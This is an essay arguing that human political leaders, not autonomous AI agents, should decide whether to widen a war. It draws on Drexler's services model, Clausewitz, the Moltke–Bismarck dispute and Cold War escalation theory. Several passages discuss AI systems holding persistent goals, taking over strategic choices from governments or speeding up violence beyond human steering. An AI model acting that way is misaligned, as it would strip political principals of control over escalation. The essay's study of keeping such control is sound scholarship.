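# Political control of escalation as an argument for human-set goals in AI-assisted conflict

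## What is the argument, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Political control of escalation is the principle that a government, rather than its armed forces or their machines, decides whether to widen a war. To escalate is to cross a limit that the parties had so far treated as bounding the conflict, such as a limit on weapons, targets or the countries involved. In debates about advanced AI, the principle supports the argument that decisions to widen a war are value judgments that belong to human leaders, and that AI can do the remaining work as a series of limited tasks. This argument opposes the view that an AI able to cope with war, where an opponent can change the stakes or the rules at any moment, would have to be an autonomous agent with lasting goals.

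The dispute is between service-style AI, which performs bounded tasks on request and keeps no aim once a task ends, and agents with a persistent autonomous goal, which keep an aim across tasks and act on it unasked. The tasks of service-style AI are limited in scope, resources and time. The word "goal" blurs the difference between the two designs. Boudry complains in *What Does AI Want?* that it covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and serve self-preservation, and the narrow targets that programmers set for a machine. A chess program has a goal only in the programmers' sense, since it tries to win the game but keeps no aim afterwards. A system's principal is the person or body on whose authority it acts, in war usually a political leader or a government.

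### What games leave out

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. In 2019 its AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each player sees only part of the map. These systems showed that a machine can plan far ahead, sacrifice material and outwit a determined opponent without having any aim that outlasts the game.

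However, people gave AlphaZero the rules and the winning condition. Its opponents could not bring in allies or offer territory to end the game, as states at war can.

Suppose two states, A and B, are fighting over an island, and both have so far kept the fighting to the island and the waters around it. A's AI routes convoys, allocates interceptors and forecasts B's next move, all to help A hold the island. B then bombs a port in a third country, C, through which A's supplies pass. The AI can find another port, but C may now enter the war or ask A for protection. A has to decide whether it is fighting for C as well, whether ports inside B have become fair targets, and whether the island is worth a regional war. The AI can't settle these questions by being good at holding the island, because the attack has put that goal itself in doubt. This kind of conflict is open-world, meaning that the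 permitted moves, the stakes and what counts as winning can all change while it goes on.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, traces the difference between commercial and military AI to institutions. He argues that commercial AI works because commerce is orderly, with shared data standards, courts that enforce agreements, and stable expectations between people. War happens where no government stands over the parties. Borrowing from economics, he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning automates prediction, while judgment is the ranking of outcomes. In his example, a forecasting system can give the probability of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it. Full automation becomes feasible where someone can specify the decision in advance (if X, then Y)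 and plenty of data exist for recognising X. Video games meet both conditions, with a clear goal and millions of past games to learn from.

An opponent has good reason to undermine both conditions. Lindsay expects adversaries of an automated force to move the fighting to places and targets for which its systems have no training, and he notes that such moves both degrade the data and force combatants to reconsider what they want. He also cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme and published his objections in 1985. Parnas pointed out that fire-control software rests on assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. His case is milder than the port example because only the inputs change, while the purpose (shooting down missiles) stays the same.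 Better engineering might in principle solve that problem, but it would not settle whether A should fight for C.

Lindsay uses a *Star Trek* episode, previously discussed by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, to consider whether warring parties could agree to keep the rules fixed. In the episode, two planets simulate their battles and execute their own citizens instead of fighting. This arrangement depends on an institution that both sides obey, whereas war settles disputes because it works outside such rules. Lindsay still sees some order in war. Both sides showed restraint even in the world wars, and he expects automation to do well in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as logistics, personnel and medicine. Games and wars therefore differ in degree, but the argument requires only that the rules could change and that an opponent would gain by changing them.

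### Drexler's services model

The claim that AI can do without lasting goals comes from a general theory of advanced AI that has little to do with war. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges the assumption that a superintelligent system must be a single agent pursuing its own ends. It proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which AI consists of many systems that perform tasks. Developing new systems is itself a task that AI can increasingly do. Someone who needs a capability that does not yet exist asks for it, and development services design, test and deploy it. If that process can supply whatever anyone asks for, the whole collection is as general as any agent could be, even though no component needs goals beyond its task.

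In Section 12 of the report, Drexler concludes that general autonomous agents "offer no compelling value". He considers two reasons to think such agents are unavoidable. The first is that AI used to improve AI will become a self-improving agent more or less by accident. He answers that research and development can be automated piece by piece, using tools that remain separate from their products. The second is that agents would be too useful to resist. He answers that people value AI for what it does, with examples ranging from driving a car to "disarming an opponent". He expects curiosity and old ambitions to encourage people to build open-ended agents, but argues that stronger motives, including military competition, do not in themselves require such agents.

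Drexler's claim is only about what general autonomous agents would add for a user who already had the services. He allows for agents among the services, provided that they are stable and bounded. He thinks somebody will probably build general autonomous agents unless others actively prevent it, and he concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. In November 2025 he returned to the subject in an essay whose title states his view of existing systems, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He argued that people's intuition is otherwise because every intelligence they had known before came from biological evolution.

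Conflict is the hard case for the thesis, but section 12 covers it in half a sentence. The examples Drexler discusses at length elsewhere in the report, such as engineering design and biomedical research, are easier because nearly everyone involved wants the task to succeed. He also observes that human oversight of medical research is part of the task, because law and institutional rules require it. A belligerent has neither advantage. Its opponent is actively looking for whatever the task description left out, and a side that stops to ask for new instructions may lose ground while it waits.

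There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that competence at long tasks goes together with something like desire. Long tasks involve obstacles that nobody listed in advance, and a system that keeps getting past them to reach the same end behaves as if it wanted that end. He grants that language models show no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to produce them. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that a person can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this shows planning without one particular desire, not planning without any desire. If Soares is right, the problem should be worst in war, where an intelligent enemy creates the obstacles.

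Military writers have a more practical version of the rival picture. RAND's *AI as Strategist* invites readers to imagine AI agents pursuing relative advantage on behalf of national governments. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* predicts that the first nation to fully adopt agentic systems for military decision-making will shape the century, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells AI to the Pentagon. But an "agentic" system may just be one that takes many steps without supervision. If it stops when its mission ends, it fits Drexler's model, so enthusiasm for such systems is weak evidence that lasting goals would help.

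### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the reply runs as follows.

1. Game-playing AI succeeds where people have already fixed the rules and the stakes.
2. War does not fix them. Any party can change the permitted moves, the stakes or the meaning of winning while the war goes on.
3. To make such a change, or to choose an answer to an opponent's, is to trade one value against another: soldiers' lives against territory, say, or an ally's safety against the risk of a larger war.
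4. Trades of this kind belong to those who hold political authority.
5. Once the people with that authority have made the trade, the work that remains consists of bounded tasks.

The conclusion is that an AI can help a state through an open-world conflict without persistent goals of its own.

In this reply, defenders of the services view concede much to the rival view. When B bombs the port, something must carry over from the old contest to the new one, or A would have no basis for preferring one response to another. Believers in autonomous agents conclude that the AI needs an aim deeper than holding the island. On the services view, A's government already has that deeper aim. It cared about the island for some reason and can ask whether that reason still holds. The government then issues new tasks: protect shipping to C until a stated date, prepare options against B's ports, and attack nothing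 outside the island without further orders. The AI starts again with a new measure of success, much as AlphaZero could go from chess to Go, although the government may have to make the change at short notice and with incomplete information.

### Two claims that can come apart

The argument has two claims. The authority claim is that human principals should make decisions to widen a conflict or change its rules. It rests on premises 3 and 4, which are that these decisions trade values against one another and that such trades belong to political authority. Premise 2 identifies when these decisions arise. The sufficiency claim is that, once humans make those decisions, service-style AI can do the rest as well as an agent with persistent goals. It rests on premise 5 and on Drexler's section 12, because it requires that services perform the remaining tasks as well as the agent would, not just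 that those tasks be bounded.

Someone can hold either claim without the other. A general might agree that only the cabinet may widen the war and still believe that a six-month campaign between cabinet decisions needs a system that holds the campaign's aim throughout. A technocrat might think services are adequate and then ask one of them whether to bomb B's ports. That service would have no lasting goal, but it would still be making the choice that the authority claim reserves for people. Each claim therefore needs its own support, with evidence about whether the services work and a separate political argument about who should decide.

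Lindsay's account of judgment supports the claim that somebody has to rank the outcomes before prediction is of any use, but he gives much less support to premise 5. He expects factions within a government to disagree about war aims, and he describes real military software as loops within loops that people must keep repairing and renegotiating as circumstances change. If he is right, the bounded tasks do not follow neatly from the leaders' decisions. Some of his pessimism concerns the limits of AI as he saw them in 2023, and the argument can set that part aside because it assumes very capable systems, but no improvement in the software would end disagreements over what the war is for.

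### Where the argument comes from

Drexler himself argues for most of the sufficiency claim but little of the authority claim. He predicts, mainly on grounds of competitiveness, that senior decision makers will retain their authority over strategy unless someone dislodges them, but he does not say that they have a right to it. In section 27 of his report, he accepts that missile defence and other fast exchanges will push control towards machines. He argues that strategic decisions differ because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria may be ambiguous. An AI that could make excellent decisions could also offer excellent options, so a leader who keeps the choice gives up little. He cites American nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades even though it provides for immediate retaliation.

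Drexler comes closest to premise 3 in his remark about ambiguous criteria and his advice on how AI should present options. Where costs, benefits and risks have no common measure, he recommends Pareto criteria, which discard an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. A person then weighs the remaining options, as the authority claim says a person should. But his reason is uncertainty about human preferences, and he likewise warns against ceding high-level decisions "absent high confidence" that AI choices will match those preferences. An AI that reliably chose as its principals would have chosen would therefore weaken Drexler's case for keeping humans in charge, but not the authority claim, which concerns who is entitled to choose.

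The idea that political purpose should govern the conduct of war comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Drexler's reference list does not include Clausewitz, or Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, the best-known Cold War theorists of escalation. Lindsay often quotes Clausewitz, mostly on war's friction and unpredictability, but does not cite Drexler. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine has asked a different question, whether an AI beyond human comprehension could falsify Clausewitz's theory of war. No published work appears to combine the services model with Clausewitz's premise, so the five steps are best read as a reconstruction from separate literatures and should not all be attributed to Drexler.

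The authority claim appears on its own in defence writing. Nous Group's *The human firewall*, a consultancy paper that quotes Clausewitz, reserves intent, escalation and proportionality for commanders. INSS's *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Defense University, argues that a faster pace of engagement does not lessen human accountability for the use of force. The question is already practical, since *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) describes AI-driven systems beginning to influence states' decisions about whether and when to fight.

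These versions are not quite the premise that the argument needs. Nous Group writes about commanders, who are themselves agents of a political principal, and bases their authority on the claim that only humans can weigh legitimacy, alliance politics and the risk of escalation. Lindsay also writes of value judgments that an AI system cannot make. Taken literally, these claims are a weak basis for the argument, because a current language model will rank the outcomes of a war when asked. Premise 4 has to hold even if the model ranks them well.

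## What did Clausewitz say about politics and escalation?

Clausewitz served against Napoleon in both the Prussian and Russian armies and left *On War* unfinished when he died in 1831. His widow Marie published it from papers in various states of revision. Bassford (2022) reports in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'* that most scholars think Clausewitz carefully revised the first chapter of Book 1 late in life but never revised the rest to match. Bassford also counts the second half of Book 8, the book on war plans, among the late writing. These two parts contain Clausewitz's fullest statements about politics and the conduct of war.

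### The pull towards extremes

Clausewitz begins *On War* by comparing war to a duel, picturing two wrestlers who each try to throw the other. He defines war as an act of force meant to make an opponent do our will. From this bare definition he derives three "reciprocal actions", in which each side's conduct pushes the other to go further.

Clausewitz describes three ways in which opponents push each other to escalate. First, a side that limits its violence is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so each has reason to match the other's violence and then exceed it. Second, an enemy who can still fight may recover and dictate terms, so neither side is safe until it has disarmed the other. Third, each side estimates the other's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treats as the product of the means available and the strength of the will to use them. It then raises its own effort to overcome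 that resistance, and the other side does the same.

This is a theory of escalation, though Clausewitz doesn't call it that. It deals with rising effort in general, whereas modern definitions focus on crossing a particular limit. He presents it as an exercise in pure logic. He thinks real wars would go to the extreme only if they broke out suddenly, with no connection to the states' earlier dealings, if a single blow (or several at once) settled them, and if the result were final, so that nobody had to consider the politics of the peace.

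He denies that real wars work this way. States know something about each other beforehand and can judge an opponent by what it is and does, instead of assuming the worst. They cannot use all their strength at once, since they cannot move their rivers, fortresses and whole population to the front, and allies often join late. The losing state often regards its defeat as a temporary harm that later politics may repair. So each side does less than it could, which gives the other a reason to do less too.

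Clausewitz also asks why armies spend so much of a war doing nothing, when a delay that helps one side ought to hurt the other. Part of his answer is that defence is stronger than attack, so a side that would gain by acting now may still be too weak to take the offensive. The other part is that commanders know little about the enemy and tend to overestimate him. These pauses move war further from the extreme and give people time to correct their errors.

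### Political purpose and military aim

Clausewitz argues that not every war has to be fought to the limit, and that how hard a state should fight depends on its political purpose (*Zweck*), what it wants from the war. He distinguishes this from the military aim (*Ziel*), what its forces try to achieve in the fighting. The two can coincide, as when a state goes to war for a province and its army conquers that province. Otherwise the military aim has to be an equivalent, something valuable enough to secure the purpose when the parties make peace. Sometimes the equivalent must be larger than the purpose itself.

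Suppose A is fighting the island war against B to keep its shipping safe. Holding the island is then a military aim, which A could give up if a treaty protected its ships. An AI instructed only to hold the island would have no way to infer this.

The purpose of a war also affects how much effort it is worth. A state that demands little can expect less resistance and will more readily drop its demand if the war goes badly. In a prefatory notice to the book, Clausewitz distinguishes wars to overthrow the enemy from wars to make only some conquests on his frontier. But he does not claim that the purpose alone shows how much effort is right. The same purpose can rouse one people and leave another indifferent, and where two nations already hate each other, a minor quarrel can produce an explosive reaction.

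People who cite Clausewitz often miss this distinction. Bassford recalls an official briefing soon after the 2003 American invasion of Iraq that began by calling the objectives there "quite limited", although they included destroying the Iraqi army and replacing the whole political order. Almost all his military students call the 1989 invasion of Panama a limited war because it was easy and cheap. In both cases the speakers seem to have judged the war by its cost or geography, whereas Clausewitz would have looked first at what the United States was trying to do to the other state.

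Clausewitz expects a war's political purpose to keep guiding it after the fighting starts. If war were pure violence, he writes, it would displace policy as soon as policy had started it, like a mine that can explode only in the direction its builders set. Real wars last long enough for an intelligence to steer them, so policy should influence them continuously, as far as the forces it has released allow. He adds that leaders may have to change the purpose when they learn what their means can do.

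### Grammar without logic

Book 8 applies this to the planning of wars. In chapter 6B Clausewitz argues that governments continue their dealings with each other during war, and that war does not replace those dealings with a condition under its own laws. He compares war to a language in which governments go on expressing their thoughts. War's "grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic". The grammar is the military rules about what armies can do and how, while the logic is the reasoning about their purpose, which comes from policy.

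From this he concludes that the military point of view must be subordinate to the political one, since policy created the war. He thinks it wrong to treat a major military plan as a matter for purely military opinion, and he dismisses theorists who would give a commander all available forces and let him draw up a purely military plan. He says that people who complain of harmful political interference are really objecting to the policy. But he grants that statesmen who misunderstand armies give orders that defeat their own purpose, much as someone who speaks a foreign language poorly says what he doesn't mean.

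Clausewitz says political considerations influence the plans of the war and the campaign, and often even the battle, but do not decide where to post guards or send patrols. He recommends bringing the commander-in-chief into the cabinet so that the cabinet can share in the main decisions of the campaign. An editor changed this passage in the German edition of 1853 so that the commander instead took part in the cabinet's decisions, and many later German officers read that version.

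Clausewitz made the same argument in his correspondence. In December 1827 Carl von Roeder, a Prussian staff officer, sent him two strategic exercises with proposed solutions. Clausewitz's replies, dated 22 and 24 December, appeared in English as *Two Letters on Strategy* (1984). In the first, he says that no one can judge a major strategic question on purely military grounds, or solve it with a purely military scheme. He objects that the exercise leaves out what the two states want from the war. It specifies the forces but not the politics, and in this way resembles the games that AI has mastered.

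Clausewitz calls war the human activity most like a game of cards. He means that it depends on chance and on courage under uncertainty. He immediately adds that war is a serious means to a serious end.

### Moltke against Bismarck

The classic test of the doctrine was the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Within weeks, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff, had destroyed or trapped most of the regular French army, but a new republican government fought on and the Germans besieged Paris. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, wanted a quick peace treaty.

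Moltke accepted that politics decides whether to start a war and what to do with the result, but he wanted the army to operate independently in between. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a later German general quoted in Saunders's *Logic and Grammar*, summarized Moltke's position as being that policy must never interfere in the conduct of the war or prescribe how the army reaches its military object. This position led to a dispute with Bismarck in the autumn and winter of 1870. According to the New Statesman (2023), Moltke proposed prolonging the war to try to destroy France totally, and Bismarck successfully opposed him because he feared Russia would enter the conflict. Bismarck also dreaded a European congress, at which the other powers could have dictated the terms of peace.

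One of their quarrels began in early December, when Moltke wrote to General Trochu, who was both governor of Paris and president of the French government. Bismarck protested to King Wilhelm I in a document that survives as *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France*. He says in it that he had obtained the King's permission to stop the letter, but it had already gone to the outposts. He feared that the French would take any German approach as a sign that Germany needed a quick peace. He asked the King to order the army to consult him on all military talks that touched on politics, and to let him ask the General Staff about the military situation. In late January 1871 the King largely took his side, and an armistice followed within days.

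Moltke's division of labour resembles a tempting way to use a capable AI, in which the government sets the aim at the start, the system wins the war, and the government returns to make peace. Bismarck objected that other states could act in the meantime. Russia in 1870 was like country C in the island example, because its entry would have changed what the war was about. An army doing well against France had no particular reason to weigh that danger, but the prime minister did.

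The episode is an imperfect example of civilian moderation. The editors of Bismarck's protest write that he also wanted to secure his own ascendancy, and that he appealed to the King when negotiations over the structure of the new German Empire were at their most delicate. They describe him as less interested than Moltke in continuing the bombardment of Paris. Histories of the siege more often describe Bismarck as pressing for the bombardment and the General Staff as holding back for practical reasons. If those histories are right, Bismarck wanted to keep the war from spreading but was also willing to shell Paris to end it sooner.

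### A description of war or a rule for it?

*The Prussian Triangle of Leadership in the Face of a People's War* (Förster and Nagler, 1997) considers Moltke's quarrel with political leaders in light of Clausewitz's view that they rank above military commanders. It notes that such conflicts marked German civil-military relations until 1945. But if war is by nature a continuation of policy, it's hard to see how Moltke could have broken Clausewitz's doctrine.

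Clausewitz describes wars as products of political conditions, and he also tells governments how they ought to conduct them. Readers easily confuse these claims, partly because the German word *Politik* covers both a policy that some authority pursues and politics in the broad sense, as the historian Hew Strachan explains in a passage that Saunders quotes. Every war grows out of politics in the broad sense, but some wars don't follow a policy that a government has chosen and kept to.

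Saunders argues that the description fits even the First World War, which critics see as a slaughter without political use, because changing political aims governed the fighting throughout. He cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's finding that no civilians controlled the German war plans of 1914, which left the army free to commit to a wildly over-ambitious offensive. Saunders takes this to show that generals can influence policy too, since Clausewitz does not attribute policy to the government alone. But if whatever the generals decide counts as policy, no war could be evidence against the doctrine, and the doctrine would give no reason to prefer a chancellor's judgment to a general's.

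The authority claim therefore has to rest on the rule. Clausewitz's main reason for the rule is that an instrument should serve the purpose it was chosen for. A commander who knows only the military aim can't tell when that aim is no longer worth the sacrifices it requires. Clausewitz also calls policy the trustee of all the community's interests against other states, though he mostly assumes this rather than arguing for it. He admits that policy may serve the ambition or vanity of those in power, but calls this beside the point.

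Under this rule, policy can escalate a war as well as restrain it. Clausewitz says that war becomes more ambitious and vigorous as policy does, and can reach its absolute form. A war of national survival may look purely military because its political purpose and military aim nearly coincide, but he insists it is as political as a border skirmish. His main example is the French Revolution, which transformed warfare because a new kind of government could call on the whole people. Raymond Aron, the French sociologist who wrote a major study of Clausewitz, likewise held that policy can moderate a war or push it towards total war.

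Elsewhere in Book 8, Clausewitz says that when both sides have weak motives, the art of war shrinks to prudence, and its main concern is to keep the half-hearted war from becoming a real one. This is close to what later writers call managing escalation. But the restraint comes from the weak motives. Someone who favours human control because they think people are more cautious than machines needs evidence from outside *On War* about how each behaves.

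### Critics of the doctrine

Erich Ludendorff, who had largely directed Germany's war effort from 1916 to 1918, reversed Clausewitz's doctrine in *Der totale Krieg* (1935). He argued that modern war is a whole people's struggle for existence, so politics must serve the conduct of war. Clausewitz could accept that some wars threaten a nation's existence, but he would deny that the threat makes the general's view supreme, because somebody has to judge whether survival is really at stake and whether a negotiated peace might secure it. Germany badly needed someone to make that judgment in the summer of 1918, but Ludendorff did not press for an armistice until the end of September.

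The British writer Basil Liddell Hart blamed Clausewitz for encouraging mass slaughter, and the military historian John Keegan linked Clausewitz's influence to the attrition of 1914–18. The charge fits the early pages on force without limit much better than the chapter as a whole, and a reader who stops at those pages mistakes one side of a contrast for a recommendation. Bassford thinks the text is partly to blame for this misreading. The phrase "absolute war" appears only in the older half of Book 8, and he argues that Clausewitz had dropped it in favour of a contrast between war as an ideal and war as people actually fight it.

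Keegan's deeper objection, in *A History of Warfare* (1993), was that war is older than the state and that many peoples have fought for reasons of culture or ritual rather than policy. Martin van Creveld argued in *The Transformation of War* (1991) that Clausewitz's scheme suits wars between states but fails for guerrillas, militias and people who fight because fighting matters to them. He was criticizing the "trinity" at the end of Clausewitz's first chapter, which consists of violent passion, the play of chance, and subordination to policy. Clausewitz links passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and his army, and policy with the government.

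Defenders answer that a guerrilla movement has political purposes too, and that only the three tendencies matter. Hoffman, in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, treats the link with people, army and government as secondary. This is a good reply to van Creveld, but it weakens the authority claim. Clausewitz's plainest statement about who should decide, that the political objects "belong to the Government alone", is in the same passage that assigns the tendencies to actors. Defenders who play down the assignment to make the theory fit guerrillas cannot then rely on it to argue that a cabinet should control an AI.

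### Would a war between machines still be war?

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Compagnoni (2023) discusses an earlier article by Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who argued that AI does not change the nature of war. Alloui-Cros wrote that AI was a tool that compressed time but could not make complex decisions, and that people would always have a choice about the course of a war. Compagnoni thinks this is probably right about the AI systems of the time, but he asks about a general AI that is conscious and far more intelligent than people.

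Compagnoni divides Clausewitz's definition of war into violence, purpose and a relation between communities. Two perfectly rational AI commanders might calculate the result of a battle and decline to fight it. Clausewitz mocked such calculation as a kind of algebra, because he thought passion would always interfere. If an AI turned violent without a purpose it had freely chosen, Compagnoni would call the result an "unnatural disaster". He also doubts that a superior intelligence would share enough understanding with people to be at war with them, since people do not wage war on apes.

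Much of this depends on his contested view that an AI needs consciousness to have intentions. Even if he is right, an AI that destroyed a city without a purpose would do as much harm whether or not scholars called it war, and its owners would still have to answer for having built it.

Compagnoni's remarks about a very intelligent AI that is not conscious and that people control are more relevant here, because they come closest to describing service-style AI. He says people could program such a system to stay within policy limits, but policy would still play a smaller part once the fighting had begun. War would then resemble the mine that Clausewitz contrasted with it, because programmers would fix the direction of the explosion in advance. If the machines fought without pause, leaders would also lose the intervals in which Clausewitz expected them to steer the war. Compagnoni fears that two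 sides with such systems would simply speed up the violence.

Hoffman, who wrote in the winter of 2017–18, expects less change. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, had told a conference in 2017 that he was coming to believe AI would change the nature of war. The historian Williamson Murray denied that any amount of computing power would let people foresee how an enemy will adapt. Hoffman accepts that machines may alter the balance among passion, chance and policy, but he expects war to remain politically directed violence even with intelligent machines at every level. He is predicting how people will use their machines, and he could be wrong if they let political direction lapse.

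### How far Clausewitz supports the authority claim

Clausewitz's argument that policy should direct soldiers applies in part to machines. An AI that runs a campaign is in Moltke's position, because it has a military aim and great skill in pursuing it, but neither is enough to determine whether the aim still serves the political purpose of the war. If a victorious general is not entitled to settle that question on military grounds, neither is a system that plans campaigns better than any general. This supports the premise that widening a war means trading one value against another.

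Clausewitz gives less support to the premise that such trades belong to people who hold political authority. He never had to argue that policymakers should be human, because all possible policymakers were human. He says the director of policy needs distinguished intellect and strength of character, and considers particular experience much less important. Someone could argue that an advanced AI has at least the intellect. An AI that governed, and chose the purposes of a war as well as the means, would not violate his principle that the military view should be subordinate to the political one.

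Clausewitz also does not base the government's authority on the consent of the people who will fight and die. He wrote as the servant of a king and assumed that the state could speak for the community. Anyone who wants to keep an AI from taking the government's place needs to explain why decisions about war belong to the people who must live with them, or to officials accountable to those people.

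## Why would widening a war be a value judgment?

Clausewitz explained why opponents push each other towards greater violence, but the modern theory of escalation dates from the Cold War, when American strategists wanted to know how a war involving nuclear powers might stay small. They concluded that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same limits, often without discussing them. Widening a war means crossing one of these limits, and anyone considering this has to weigh what they hope to gain against what might follow.

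### Limits that both sides can see

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described limited war as bargaining. He thought all-out war was a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses, but that both sides in a limited war can reach an outcome they accept. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, they often do so through tacit agreements about how they fight as well as how the war ends. Schelling saw room for bargaining even at the end of the Second World War. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* (1966) reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he points out that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender.

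Enemies who aren't talking need limits that each can expect the other to notice. When Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. In war, rivers, borders and differences of kind can serve as such limits. Two armies can both observe a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but "a little gas" would leave each guessing how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, American bombers attacked targets up to the Yalu River, the border between North Korea and China, but left the Chinese bases beyond it alone. Chinese aircraft did not attack the ports and supply lines of the American-led United Nations forces, as General Omar Bradley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in a closed session in 1951.

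A government cannot easily cancel such a limit by itself. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said the administration must somehow remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Within weeks the president approved a policy document that treated them as no less available than other munitions. Schelling recalled this in the lecture excerpted in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, and remarked that declaring a taboo extinct does not easily dispel it.

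In *On Escalation* (1965), the physicist turned strategist Herman Kahn arranged the possible steps in a superpower confrontation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis that neither side takes very seriously to uncontrolled nuclear war. More than half the rungs involved some use of nuclear weapons. In a passage reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he also compared the ladder to an elevator stopping at the seven floors of a department store. Kahn called it a "scenario generator", meant to help people imagine how a crisis might develop, and did not claim that every crisis would climb it in order.

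In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND find two faults with Kahn's ladder. First, people can't always rank its steps. For example, it is unclear whether a first gas attack on soldiers is more or less extreme than a first conventional bombing of a city. Second, governments often escalate without meaning to, but "you cannot fall up a ladder". They prefer the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst wars at the bottom. An AI that scored each move by its height on the ladder would rely on a ranking that the opponent might not share.

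In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), a study of five wars, the political scientist Richard Smoke added uncertainty to the definition of escalation. He defined it as "an action that crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war", where a saliency is a conspicuous limit of the kind Schelling described. He adds that the actor cannot know the full consequences, because the action and the opponent's reaction may together create a situation in which someone crosses further limits. On this definition, if A answers the attack on C by bombing B's ports, A is taking a gamble whose result depends partly on what B decides next.

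### Choice, misjudgment and accident

The US Air Force commissioned RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* after a 2004 war game in which uncontrolled escalation surprised both the players and the people running it. The report defines escalation more broadly than Smoke does, as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because only one participant has to consider the threshold significant, a state can escalate a war without knowing it. The report distinguishes vertical escalation (new weapons or kinds of target), horizontal escalation (new places) and political escalation (larger aims or looser rules of conduct), but notes that a single act can be all three. It puts more weight on how escalation comes about than on these categories.

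A state escalates deliberately when it takes an action that it knows will or may cross a threshold. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break Britain's war economy. The decision helped bring the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not realise that its opponent will see the action as escalation. In 1995, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles before in that conflict, interpreted the attack as a major escalation.

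Accidental escalation results from events that national leaders never intended, such as navigation errors or misunderstood orders. In August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The premise that widening a war involves a trade between values applies most directly to deliberate escalation, because only then does someone knowingly accept the risk. As far as the NATO planners knew, they were deciding which weapon would work. The RAND study recommends finding out where an opponent's thresholds lie, so that leaders either respect them or cross them on purpose. Finding those thresholds is a forecasting task that suits service-style AI. If the AI did it well, political leaders would have more decisions to make, because each warning would show them that a seemingly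 routine choice of weapon was also a choice about widening the war.

Some scholars think people worry too much about wars nobody chose. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a claim about how wars start, and unintended escalation may be more common once fighting is under way. But it suggests that leaders usually make a deliberate choice at some point on the way to a larger war.

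### Why better forecasts leave more to judge

Lindsay's division of a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action goes back to his work with the economist Avi Goldfarb. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from what is known, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an enemy's next move. Judgment means putting a value on each outcome, and in war it includes choosing objectives and setting limits on how soldiers may pursue them.

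Their argument about the value of judgment comes from elementary economics. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so they buy more butter when the price of bread falls. Machine learning lets people make more predictions for the same money, and acting on a prediction requires judgment about how much the predicted outcomes matter. Before it had AI, A's staff might have had time to work out the consequences of two responses to the attack on C's port. An AI can forecast the consequences of fifty, including the chance that C joins the war, the number of civilians who would flee and the effect on A's food imports. Someone then has to decide how much each of these matters relative to the island.

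Goldfarb and Lindsay make an exception for decisions that people can specify in advance, because one judgment then covers many cases. Their example is medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient's needs. They expect people to keep their advantage over AI where data are sparse and judgment is difficult, as in strategy and command. A decision to widen a war usually meets both conditions. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that wars fought with AI will probably involve significant uncertainty and chronic controversy.

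The economic argument shows that judgment will be in greater demand, but not whose judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay call it an open question who makes the judgments for any given AI, and when. They assume that machines will be of little help with political preferences and moral values, which was reasonable for the prediction software of 2020. Lindsay was less definite in a 2022 article from Georgia Tech. After listing the parts of a decision that armed forces have already automated, he asked when people would automate judgment, or whether some parts of it would resist automation.

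### A worked example

Suppose A's forecasters say that keeping to the existing limits gives A a 50% chance of achieving its aim. Bombing B's ports would raise this to 80% but would add a 5% chance of general war. Give the aim a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, and let L be the cost of general war in the same units. If L is 10, general war would be ten times as bad as achieving the aim would be good. The expected values are then:

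- staying within the limits: 0.50
- widening the war: 0.80 − 0.05L

Widening the war is better only if the gain of 0.30 exceeds 0.05L, so L must be below 6. If the added risk of general war is 1% instead of 5%, the threshold for L rises to 30. In general, the threshold is the gain in the chance of success divided by the added risk.

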